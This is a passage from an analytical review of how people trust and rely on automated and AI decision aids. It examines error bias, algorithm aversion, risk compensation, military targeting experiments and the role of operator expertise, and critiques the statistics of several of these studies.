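Designers can usually trade false alarms for misses by changing how much evidence an aid needs before it gives an alert. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (*Human Factors*, 2026) examines how an aid's error bias, meaning its tendency towards one kind of mistake, affects trust and dependence in a simulated drone collision-avoidance task.

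The kind of mistake an aid makes matters even when overall accuracy is the same. Suppose drones come near each other 1,000 times, 200 of these encounters would end in a collision, and two aids each make 100 mistakes.

| | Cautious aid | Quiet aid |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 80 | 20 |
| Misses | 20 | 80 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 69% (180 of 260) | 86% (120 of 140) |
| Share of silences that are right | 97% (720 of 740) | 91% (780 of 860) |

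Both aids are right 90% of the time, so an operator who knows only that figure can't tell how she should respond to hers. With the cautious aid, she should check alerts before turning and can give more attention to other work when there is no alert. With the quiet aid, she should turn promptly after an alert and keep watching the airspace herself the rest of the time.

Operators probably notice false alarms more easily than misses. A false alarm interrupts them, and they soon see that nothing was there. They may never notice a miss if the drones pass safely anyway. This could explain why false alarms had a wider effect on behaviour than misses in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues described earlier. Making an aid more sensitive as a precaution may lead operators to miss more, because they stop responding to its alarms.

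However, false alarms don't always reduce trust. In Knocton and colleagues' mine-hunting experiment, trust did not drop significantly in a block with twice as many false alarms. Participants had to judge every image anyway, so a false alarm caused them little trouble. An alarm that interrupts other work is much more annoying.

### Moral stakes and blame

People may also reject software's advice because they think a machine shouldn't be involved in the decision. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, found that people held this attitude towards driving, legal, medical and military decisions. They linked it to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel. People objected less when the machine only gave advice, so the attitude should be weaker towards decision support than towards autonomous weapons. The senior officers in Lushenko's study also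 trusted AI a little more for gathering intelligence than for carrying out strikes.

Fear of blame can have the same effect in someone who has no moral objection. The air-defence officer had to be 75% sure before firing, because a wrongful strike counted as a loss of 3 and a missed target as a loss of 1. Suppose he expects an inquiry to treat him more harshly if he kills the wrong people on a computer's advice than on a colleague's. If this raises his own loss from 3 to 4, he needs to be 80% sure before acting on the computer's advice. If he is 78% sure, he will fire when an analyst identified the target but not when software did, even though he considers the two equally reliable.

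Fear of blame can also make operators more likely to accept advice. A hospital that makes doctors justify in writing every departure from the software's advice gives them a reason to accept bad recommendations. It is worth checking what happens to operators who follow wrong advice or overrule correct advice before assuming that they dislike machines.

### Algorithm appreciation

People sometimes give more weight to a machine's advice than to a person's. In a series of experiments with members of the public, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that participants revised their estimates further towards the same advice if they thought it came from an algorithm than if they thought it came from people. This held when they judged a person's weight from a photograph, and when they forecast the popularity of songs and whether two people would be attracted to each other.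 When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result, the researchers expected participants to be averse to the algorithm's advice.

In the photograph task, participants gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 if they believed it was an algorithm's and 0.30 if they believed it was people's. The advice was actually an average of many earlier participants' guesses, which is usually much more accurate than one person's guess. The best weight was therefore probably well above 0.5, which would mean that participants gave the advice too little weight even when they believed it was an algorithm's.

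Differences in what participants knew and what they were choosing between explain much of the conflict with Dietvorst and colleagues' findings. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, participants who hadn't seen the model's results were also much more willing to use it than those who had. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms was weaker when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own than when the alternative was another person's estimate. Someone can think that a computer guesses weights better than a stranger does but worse than she does. The preference was also weaker among people who made forecasts for a living.

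Logg and colleagues let people adjust their estimates part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst and colleagues made them choose one forecaster. A person with mild doubts about the model can adjust a little less when partial adjustment is allowed, but the same doubts may lead her to reject the model altogether when she has to choose.

People will therefore probably welcome a new tool if they have little confidence in their own answers and have not yet seen it fail. Operators are more likely to resist it if they have a strong view of their own, have seen it make a bad mistake or expect to be held responsible for the outcome. Neither paper tested what happens when soldiers have to approve a strike.

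### *Black Box Warfare*

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) reports the largest experiment on that question. Law scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler and political scientist Michael Gross ran it. When they planned the project, they thought officers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because of worries about the technology's limits and who would be accountable (University of Haifa, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*).

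According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers built a detailed replica of the interface and functions of an AI system used in military targeting. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total. Participants decided whether to approve strikes in simulated scenarios, and the researchers varied whether the intelligence came from the AI system or from human intelligence officers.

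*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers than when it came from an AI system. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property. The study found no evidence of automation bias. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, although the abstract reports only that explanations reduced the aversion to AI advice. The abstract also reports that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation.

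This result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for algorithms. The study compared a machine with other people, as most of Logg and colleagues' experiments did, but its participants preferred the people. The participants were military personnel rather than members of the public, and they were deciding whether to kill someone rather than guessing a weight. Either difference could explain why the results differed.

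The abstract and Shereshevsky's summary give the direction of the effect but not its size. The abstract calls the evidence strong, but the effect could still be small. If each experiment split about 1,000 people evenly between the two sources and each person made one decision, a gap of six or seven percentage points would be statistically significant.

The gap may be larger at high collateral damage because soldiers trust the software slightly less than human analysts, which is a simpler explanation than a moral objection to letting machines endanger civilians. Suppose an officer believes that analysts are right 90% of the time and the software 85% of the time. If he counts a wrongful strike as three times as bad as a missed target, he needs to be 75% sure to approve a strike, so he will approve recommendations from both. If more civilians are at risk and he counts a wrongful strike as seven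 times as bad, he needs to be 87.5% sure and will approve only the analysts' recommendation. His doubt about the software is the same in both cases, but it affects his decision only when the stakes are high. Whether that doubt is justified depends on how accurate the software really is.

The finding about detailed information is encouraging but has more than one possible explanation. A commenter on Schneier on Security who had read the article writes that the first experiment compared the two sources without explanatory data, while the second showed three points of source data. If so, other differences between the experiments could account for part of the change. The gap could also have closed because people approved more of the AI's strikes, which a commander who wants them to use the system more would welcome. Or they may have approved fewer of the analysts' strikes, which would suggest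 that they had been approving human recommendations too easily.

#### Would participants have caught a wrong target?

People have cited the experiment as evidence against the fear that soldiers approve AI-recommended targets without scrutiny. Shereshevsky makes a narrower claim, that scholars have often assumed automation bias in targeting without evidence, and he stresses that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations. He is right about the missing evidence, but a comparison of approval rates measures soldiers' willingness to approve a strike, not their ability to notice that a target is wrong.

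Suppose officers review 100 recommended targets, of which 90 are valid and 10 are mistakes. They approve 80 when the source is human and 70 when it is a machine. These invented results would fit very different kinds of behaviour:

| | Valid targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human source | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Machine source, if officers spot every mistake | 70 | 0 | 70 |
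| Machine source, if officers spot no mistakes | 60 | 10 | 70 |

The approval rate in both machine rows is 10 points lower than for the human source. In one row the officers caught every mistake, but in the other they caught none and rejected 30 valid targets. Officers can therefore be averse to a machine and still miss its errors. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would need to plant errors and include evidence that could reveal them.

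The result also doesn't show that the reports about Lavender were wrong. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reportedly hurried checks to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and tiredness. An experiment can leave out the pressure and tiredness, so a soldier who is wary of an AI recommendation in a short study may still approve the fiftieth one of the day without much thought, particularly if his commander is waiting for more.

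Even if officers remained as wary in combat, the number of strikes might not fall. Shereshevsky imagines a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Officers who approved 80% of the targets from the traditional process would authorise 80 strikes a year. If they approved only 70% of the AI system's targets, they would authorise nearly 13,000.

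## How a decision aid changes the risks people take

Officers who distrust an AI system may still approve far more strikes than before if it finds far more targets. An aid can also change how much risk people accept in each decision, because operators who feel protected may check less or attempt more. Most of the theory about this comes from road safety, where researchers have argued since the 1970s about whether safer cars make people drive more dangerously.

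### Seat belts and thermostats

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes one feel safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea well known in 1975 with a study of the 1968 US safety standards for cars, which covered features such as seat belts. He argued that people can trade safety for other things, as when a driver in a safer car gives up some of the extra protection to drive faster and arrive earlier. He concluded that drivers had given up so much protection that the standards did not reduce deaths overall. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention that traces the idea's history, later research showed that his results were wrong.

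A stronger claim, risk homeostasis, comes from the psychologist Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, who argued that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on the level of risk its members accept. Homeostasis is the process by which the body keeps its temperature steady, and Wilde compared the way drivers regulate risk to a thermostat. Haga (2018), in *リスクホメオスタシス説*, describes the feedback loop for a single driver:

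1. The driver perceives a certain level of risk.
2. He compares it with the level he is prepared to accept.
3. If the road seems too dangerous, he slows down. If it seems safer than he requires, he does something riskier, such as overtaking.
4. His new behaviour changes the situation, and he judges the risk again.

The loop also covers slower decisions, such as how often to service the car. Wilde extended it to whole populations, whose accidents in one year affect how dangerous people think the roads are and so how they drive afterwards.

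Suppose a new safety feature would cut road deaths from 100 to 80 a year if everyone drove as before. With risk compensation, drivers take more risks and deaths fall only to, say, 88. With risk homeostasis, deaths return to 100 unless people also become less willing to accept risk.

There is good evidence that drivers adjust their behaviour to safety measures to some extent. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article in a workplace-safety magazine, describes a study in which people drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when they wore a seat belt. A literature review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road-safety research centre, reports that researchers have found this adaptation to several measures, both in individual behaviour and in accident figures. Hoyes et al., in *Risk homeostasis theory*, even found that people in a driving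 simulator overcompensated on some behaviours.

None of these findings shows that people generally take enough extra risk to cancel out the benefit of a safeguard. According to the ISHN article, American football players take more risks when they wear protective equipment but suffer far fewer injuries than they would without it.

O'Neill and Williams, of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, argue against the strong version of the hypothesis in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*. A thermostat sends a signal to the furnace, but they see no plausible signal that could lead millions of drivers to take just enough extra risk to keep the accident rate constant. They also note that US road deaths per head fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18% after that.

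Wilde's theory allows for such a fall, because people may have come to accept less risk. He wanted governments to bring this about deliberately. As evidence for the loop, *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless), a debate about the theory, cites countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell at first because drivers overestimated the danger and took extra care, but the improvement ended once they realised the roads were safer than they had thought.

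The switch suggests that perceived danger affects how people drive, but it doesn't show that they were returning to a fixed level of risk. They may have relaxed as the new rule became familiar. The theory is also hard to test if researchers infer the accepted level of risk from the accident rate, because they can then treat a constant rate as confirmation and explain a falling rate by saying that people now accept less risk.

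### What operators might do with the extra safety

O'Neill and Williams accept that people sometimes compensate for a safety measure, and suggest that they do so when it affects the task itself and they notice it. Drivers may go faster with better brakes or headlights because they notice the improvement at once. They have little reason to drive differently because of an airbag, which does nothing until a crash, or a stronger windscreen, which they may not even know they have.

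By this reasoning, operators should respond to a decision aid more as they would to better brakes, because they see its output while they work. They might check less, act sooner or take on harder cases.

The evidence is strongest that people check less when they have a decision aid, as they did in both the space-capsule and the prescribing experiments. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study of game players in which an AI either suggested what to do or only signalled that a position needed attention. Suggestions improved the immediate move more, but reduced players' effort and left them less prepared for the moves that followed.

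Checking less counts as risk compensation only if the operator believes the aid has made her work safer and takes more risk as a result. She may instead skip a check because she is tired or because the aid has made it unnecessary.

Taking on harder cases could do harm even if the aid improves every kind of decision. Suppose a family doctor misjudges 2% of ordinary skin marks and would misjudge 10% of difficult ones, so she sends the difficult ones to a specialist who misjudges 3%. An aid halves her error rates to 1% and 5%. She feels more capable and stops referring the difficult cases. Patients with ordinary marks are better off, but those with difficult ones now face a 5% chance of error instead of 3%. A test that gave her the same cases with and without the aid would show only the improvement in her own judgments.

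### A sham AI and a betting game

Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023), in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*, tested whether people take more risk simply because they believe an AI is helping them. They analysed data from 27 people who each played a card game in two conditions. Every round began with 27 cards face up for one second. The computer then turned them over and shuffled them too fast for anyone to follow. Players turned cards one at a time, winning 10 or 30 points for a good card and losing 250 or 750 for a bad one. They could stop whenever they liked, so turning more cards meant taking more risk.

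Players wore a cap that recorded their brain activity. In one condition, the experimenters told them that an AI was analysing the recordings and playing inaudible sounds to help them follow the cards. In the other, the experimenters told them the system was off. In fact there was never any sound, and the computer had fixed the rounds in advance.

Before playing, participants expected to score an average of 480 points with the system and 347 without it. Yet there was no clear difference overall in how many cards they turned. Only those who expected larger gains from the system turned more cards when they thought it was on.

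The paper's subtitle, which says that anticipating augmentation "increases risk-taking behavior", is therefore too broad. Villa and colleagues did not assign people to high or low expectations, so something else about the optimistic participants may explain the result. A statistical model without expectations also fitted the data about as well. But the experiment was too small to rule out an overall effect. Villa and colleagues dismiss any difference as smaller than one card, but their estimate is only half the difference because of how they coded the two conditions. People turned 18 or 19 cards on average, and the effect of the supposed help could plausibly be anything from slightly fewer cards to about two more.

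It was reasonable for someone who believed the story to turn more cards, because a player who can follow the cards faces less risk with each one. Their mistake was believing that the system had given them this ability. A doctor could similarly overestimate a real aid and still decide sensibly given what she believes.

Participants in *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022) decided whether to bet that their team would win each of a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on how well they did. Some received real advice from a more reliable AI, some received it from a less reliable one, and a control group received none.

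The AI's recommendations improved participants' performance, and changed which risks they took much more than how willing they were to take risks. Participants with the more reliable AI were better at telling good bets from bad ones, but their threshold for betting did not shift. They followed more of its recommendations to pass, but no more of its recommendations to bet, and they still gave its advice too little weight.

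Neither experiment found a clear overall increase in risk-taking, so the two results are closer than they first appear. The remaining difference may come from what the AI seemed to offer. The sham system gave no advice but supposedly made players better at the game, which gave them a reason to attempt more. The betting AI assessed each game separately and often advised against betting, so participants who trusted it had reasons for caution as well as for risk. The betting game's payoffs already rewarded risk-taking, which may have left little room for the AI to encourage more.

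An aid whose only message to a surgeon is "you will perform better with this system" may therefore affect her differently from one that sometimes recommends not operating. To test this explanation, researchers would have to compare a working aid, a sham aid and no aid on the same task, a comparison that Villa and colleagues also recommend.

There is little direct evidence on professional operators. Villa and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, and betting on basketball has little in common with reading scans. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) points out that in most research on AI advice, the stakes have little tangible effect on the people making the decisions. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) looked for experiments and surveys on AI advice under risk or conflicting information and found only six papers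 that met its criteria. In one of them, raising the risk reduced people's stated trust in the AI more than it reduced their use of its advice. We don't know whether radiologists or missile crews take more risk once they have an aid they believe in.

### Losses, inaction and blame

Besides making people feel safer, an aid could affect risk-taking by changing what they regard as a loss, which harms they feel they have caused and how likely others are to blame them.

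Loss aversion depends on what people treat as normal. Suppose an office that handled 10 cases a day can handle 30 with an aid, but only 25 if staff check each recommendation properly. Compared with the old routine, 25 is a large gain, but once managers and staff regard 30 as normal, it feels like a loss of 5. If they weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, they must value the checks as much as a gain of 10 cases to think them worthwhile, although checking reduces output by only 5. Staff may then check less even if they don't believe the aid has made their work safer.

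Omission bias is a preference for harm from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm from acting. It is separate from the omission errors that a silent tool can cause. Suppose a condition kills 20 of every 1,000 untreated patients, and a drug prevents all of these deaths but causes 10 fatal bleeds per 1,000 patients. A doctor who can't bear to cause a fatal bleed may withhold the drug, and 10 more patients per 1,000 will die.

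An aid that recommends the drug might weaken omission bias, because withholding the drug would mean overruling a recommendation instead of doing nothing. An aid that recommends waiting could strengthen the bias. The same doctor might therefore be bolder with the first aid than with the second.

Operators may also make defensive choices, meaning that they choose what will be easiest to justify afterwards over what they think is best. Suppose a radiologist considers a missed tumour 20 times as bad as a needless recall. She should then recall a woman if the chance of a tumour is above about 4.8%. The hospital now buys software that keeps a record of every mark it makes. She expects more blame for missing a tumour that the software marked, and less for one that it did not mark. If this doubles the weight she gives to a miss after a mark and halves it without one, her thresholds become:

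| | Weight she gives to a missed tumour | Chance of a tumour above which she recalls |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 20 | 4.8% |
| Software marked the patch | 40 | 2.4% |
| Software did not mark the patch | 10 | 9.1% |

She will recall a woman whose marked patch has a 3% chance of being a tumour, and send home one whose unmarked patch has a 7% chance. Both chances already take into account whether the software marked the patch. These choices protect her, but her patients would be safer if she recalled the second woman instead of the first. Her total number of recalls might not change, so a manager who looked only at that number could miss the problem.

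Dobos and colleagues discuss a related idea, moral buffering, in which people defer to a machine partly to spare themselves guilt if the decision turns out badly. This would work against the fear of blame that, as explained earlier, can make an officer reject a machine's advice. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whom inquiries have blamed in the past.

### Shoot or hold fire

The Australian experiments on decisions to shoot, in which AI labels made no detectable difference, are closer to military work. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Each of the 81 trainee officers watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds while controlling a simulated weapon with a mouse. In each clip, a stranger approached or walked past the trainees' colleagues, then produced a weapon or a harmless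 object, such as a camera. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

Some clips had no labels, and others had correct or incorrect labels imitating an AI that identifies objects on the screen. The labels had no statistically significant effect on the first 54 trainees, who saw clear footage. The researchers thought people might need the labels more if they couldn't see well, so they showed darker, blurred footage to another 27 trainees. Again the labels had no statistically significant effect.

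The trainees had a good reason to ignore the labels. Half the labels across the full set of clips were wrong, so they were no help in choosing between "armed" and "unarmed". Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. The researchers suggest using an AI that is right 80% of the time in future, which would be a much better test of whether soldiers use a helpful aid.

The experiments were also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision about an armed man in uniform, in the researchers' model, was 87% with an incorrect label and 70% with no label. Wrong information is unlikely to help that much, and the difference was not statistically significant. If a gap of 17 percentage points can be due to chance, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of similar size.

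The object the stranger held mattered much more. In one set of clear clips, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 94% when a man in uniform with an incorrect label held a rifle, but only 32% when he held a camera. By that estimate, about two-thirds of trainees would have shot an unarmed man. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape confused the trainees.

This contradicts another of the researchers' conclusions, that trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that in the clear clips, trainees were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot, which the camera result makes almost impossible. According to its caption, the chart with these figures groups the results by the participant's decision. If so, trainees who held fire were right 96% of the time and those who fired were right 69% of the time, which suggests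 that trainees were too ready to shoot. Either way, the experiments are not good evidence that soldiers prefer harmful inaction.

In the study's "ethical decisions", the trainees judged whether someone was a threat under the rules they had received. They did not have to weigh a military advantage against the lives of bystanders, and nobody would blame them for a mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend raising the stakes in future experiments to see whether people then rely on AI more or use it to shift the blame.

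### More decisions, more errors

An aid can increase the total harm from errors even if operators stay just as careful. Suppose an operator makes 10 decisions a day and gets 4% of them wrong, which averages 0.4 errors a day. An aid halves her error rate to 2%, but it also saves so much time that she now makes 30 decisions a day. She would then average 0.6 errors a day, 50% more than before.

This volume effect differs from risk compensation because the operator doesn't need to feel safer or take more risk in any single decision. The two can occur together. If she checks less and her error rate rises to 3%, she can expect 0.9 errors a day.

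| | Decisions a day | Error rate | Expected errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10 | 4% | 0.4 |
| Aid, same number of decisions | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Aid, more decisions | 30 | 2% | 0.6 |
| Aid, more decisions and less checking | 30 | 3% | 0.9 |

A higher error rate and a larger number of decisions also need different remedies. Better training might bring the error rate back from 3% to 2%, but at 30 decisions a day the operator would still make 0.6 errors a day, compared with 0.4 before the aid was introduced. To get back to 0.4, she would also have to make no more than 20 decisions a day.

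Whether the additional errors are worth it depends on what would have happened in the other 20 cases without the aid. An extra 0.2 errors a day may be acceptable if the cases are scans that nobody would have read for months, since 20 more patients get an answer. But if they are strikes that nobody would have carried out, each error may kill people who would otherwise have lived.

Some of the evidence for risk homeostasis may also be a volume effect. O'Neill and Williams quote Wilde's observation that between 1927 and 1987 road deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine, while deaths per head of population showed no clear trend. People must therefore have driven about nine times as far. Wilde counts the amount of driving as part of the risk that people accept, so he sees the flat rate per head as support for his theory. But people may have driven further because they could afford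 cars or lived further from work, without trying to restore any level of risk.

### Restraint in targeting

Making more decisions can increase harm even if every decision is correct. Shereshevsky and the law scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI targeting systems threaten what they call the principle of restraint in the laws of war. The law allows armed forces to attack enemy fighters and military objects, but it doesn't oblige them to attack every lawful target. Commanders hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they can't find and strike everything the law allows. A system that finds lawful targets much faster weakens this last limit, so armed forces can cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

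The legal principle of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. But commanders usually apply this test to one attack at a time. Suppose each strike is lawful and is expected to kill two civilians. Increasing the number of strikes from ten a week to thirty would raise weekly civilian deaths from about 20 to about 60 without making any single strike harder to justify.

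As one response, Shereshevsky and Shany consider a stricter rule for strikes that rely on these systems. The law could presume a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or permit civilian harm only when the target was of high value. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets would be difficult to define, and that defenders might respond by placing more of their forces among civilians.

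Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical, and it depends on what limits the number of strikes. If a force has aircraft and munitions to spare but too few targets, a faster system will probably lead to more strikes. If it can carry out only ten strikes a day however many targets it has, commanders could use a longer list to pick the targets that endanger the fewest civilians. He also leaves open whether states fighting a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without these systems, since they might still attack as many targets as their staff could find.

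## How novices and trained experts differ

Many of the experiments described so far recruited students or members of the public, who learned the task that day and had little to lose if they got it wrong. People who approve strikes or read scans have usually trained for years. Whether they use an aid's advice better than novices do depends on what they are experts in.

### Three kinds of expertise

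A radiologist with twenty years' experience may know nothing about machine learning, while a younger colleague may have studied it at university but read only a few hundred scans. A technician with neither background may know from watching the software run every day for a year that it goes wrong when a patient moves during the scan.

An operator with expertise in the task has evidence of her own, so she can check the tool's advice. If she knows about AI in general, she can anticipate the mistakes such systems tend to make before seeing this one make any. She learns from experience with the particular tool how often its alerts are right and which cases it gets wrong. In the odds calculation used earlier, skill at the task strengthens her own likelihood ratio. She learns the tool's likelihood ratio by using it, whereas someone with only general knowledge of AI has to guess it.

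More expertise doesn't always lead to better use of advice. A skilled operator can check an aid more easily, but she may be surer of her own answer and reject good advice more often. Researchers tend to compare groups that differ in two or three kinds of expertise at once, which makes it hard to tell which kind mattered.

### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether general knowledge of AI affects how people use advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the wings and tail of pictured aircraft to decide whether each one belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look. In most of these rounds,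 they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's "AI background" by combining quiz answers, how much the person had heard about AI, and experience of programming and using AI products. They predicted that people who knew nothing about AI would avoid its advice, people who knew a little would trust it too much, and people who knew a lot would rely on it about the right amount.

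The results seemed to fit the hypothesis. In Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, the chance that a participant switched answers after AI advice was 20% at the lowest level of AI background, rose to 25%, and fell to 16% at the highest level. They interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among people with no background, automation bias among those with a little, and then a levelling off towards appropriate reliance as background increases further.

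The switching rate alone can't support that interpretation. The advice was right or wrong at random, and the rate counts switches to right and wrong answers alike. The people who switched 25% of the time may have corrected more of their own mistakes as well as accepted more of the AI's. Participants also didn't know how accurate the advice was, so there was no correct switching rate to compare theirs with.

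The 16% figure doesn't seem to apply to anyone in the sample. The model's published coefficients give 16% for a perfect score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where they give roughly 19%. That is almost the same as the 20% at the bottom of the scale, so Horowitz and Kahn describe nearly the same amount of switching as aversion at the bottom and as appropriate reliance at the top.

It is also unclear where the peak lies. The same coefficients put it at a score of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. For most participants, the model therefore predicts only that switching rises with AI background. A simpler plot of average switching rates peaks much earlier, near the average score, and then falls. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the study included very few real experts.

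The paper's appendix has better evidence that knowledge helps. It compares switches from a wrong answer to a right one with switches from right to wrong. Among participants who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that those with more AI background were better at choosing when to follow the advice, which matters more than how often they followed it.

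Participants who were worse at the task switched more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. This is sensible, because people who are bad at a task have more to gain from advice. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, which is close to chance.

### The comparison with the Dunning-Kruger effect

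Horowitz and Kahn describe their curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. They draw on later work by Sanchez and Dunning on a "beginner's bubble", a burst of overconfidence that follows a little learning. Someone who has used a chatbot a few times might think he understands AI well without realising how it can fail.

To show overconfidence, researchers would need to compare how well people think they understand AI with how well they actually do. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge and exposure but didn't ask participants to rate their own understanding. The people in the middle of the scale may have been overconfident, or they may have had just enough good experiences with AI to expect useful advice from it.

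Overconfidence about the task itself also complicates the comparison, because an operator who overrates her own skill at identifying aircraft can be expected to take less advice from an AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) studied this effect with 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's help. According to *To Err Is AI!* (2024), that study found that people who overestimate their own competence can rely on AI too little. *To Err Is AI!* adds that underestimating the AI may have the same result, but calls for more research on whether this is part of the Dunning-Kruger effect.

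Beginners may therefore rely on an AI too much because they overrate their knowledge of AI, or too little because they overrate their ability at the task. If they overrate both, the errors may partly cancel out. "Dunning-Kruger" reasonably describes the shape of Horowitz and Kahn's curve, but their experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused it.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets knew more about AI, and about 14% answered both quiz questions correctly. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians.

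The cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians but more doubtful of its accuracy. More civilians agreed than disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, by a margin of 27 percentage points. Among cadets, more disagreed than agreed, by 7 points.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians but about equally prone to algorithm aversion, which was far more common in both groups.

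#### What the percentages measure

These percentages are hard to interpret because it is unclear which trials they are based on. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their total of 1,592 trials for civilians seems to include every easier trial with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed. The 702 civilians each did five easier trials, about 45% of them with AI advice, which would produce about 1,580.

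The table below uses the paper's counts. The rows marked "estimate" are rough calculations that Kahn and colleagues did not publish. These calculations assume that half of the advice was wrong and that first answers were as accurate as in practice.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 796 | 258 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
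| Switches as a share of trials with wrong advice (estimate) | 18% | 8% |
| "Rejections" of correct advice | 718 | 229 |
| Wrong first answers that correct advice could have fixed (estimate) | 380 | 60 |

When the advice was wrong, civilians followed it 18% of the time and cadets 8%. These rates are more informative than 9.0% and 3.9%, which are shares of all trials, including those where the advice was right. They also fit the paper's regression on trials with wrong advice, which gives 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

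The finding about algorithm aversion does not hold up. In a yes-or-no task, people can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. Cadets probably gave about 60 wrong first answers in trials with correct advice, yet the paper reports 229 rejections of correct advice. Kahn and colleagues probably counted participants as following advice only if they changed their answer. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then be counted as rejecting correct advice.

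The cadets may have been better than the civilians at accepting correct advice. If half of the advice was correct, subtracting the "rejections" leaves about 29 trials in which cadets switched to a correct answer, or roughly half of their 60 opportunities. For civilians, it leaves about 78 out of 380, or a fifth. A slightly uneven split between right and wrong advice would change these estimates considerably. Kahn and colleagues could resolve the question by publishing separate results for trials in which the AI disagreed with the first answer.

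#### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI made the cadets better calibrated, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their regression gives little support to the idea that familiarity with AI helped. Adjusting for AI background, views of AI, practice score, age and sex hardly changed the gap between the groups, and none of these factors had a significant effect of its own. If knowing more about AI had improved the cadets' calibration, adjusting for it should have narrowed the gap, unless the questionnaire measured that knowledge badly.

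The cadets may have taken the task more seriously. They received a small amount of course credit for a survey about their future profession, while the civilians were members of the public answering an opinion poll. Someone who clicked at random for both answers would switch from right to wrong in 25% of the trials with wrong advice, which is more than the civilians' 18%. A minority of careless civilians could therefore account for much of the gap. The practice score should partly reflect carelessness, but it is based on only five rounds.

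The two groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets were all at one American academy, and 72% were men, while the civilians came from nine countries and 43% were men. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The experiment couldn't measure omission errors, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers.

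Kahn and colleagues also found that cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference to the civilians. It is sensible to consider how well a system has been tested, but the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, so the cadets' response to it doesn't show that they could tell good advice from bad. The cadets treated AI and human advisers about equally, unlike the Israeli soldiers in *Black Box Warfare*, who preferred human intelligence.

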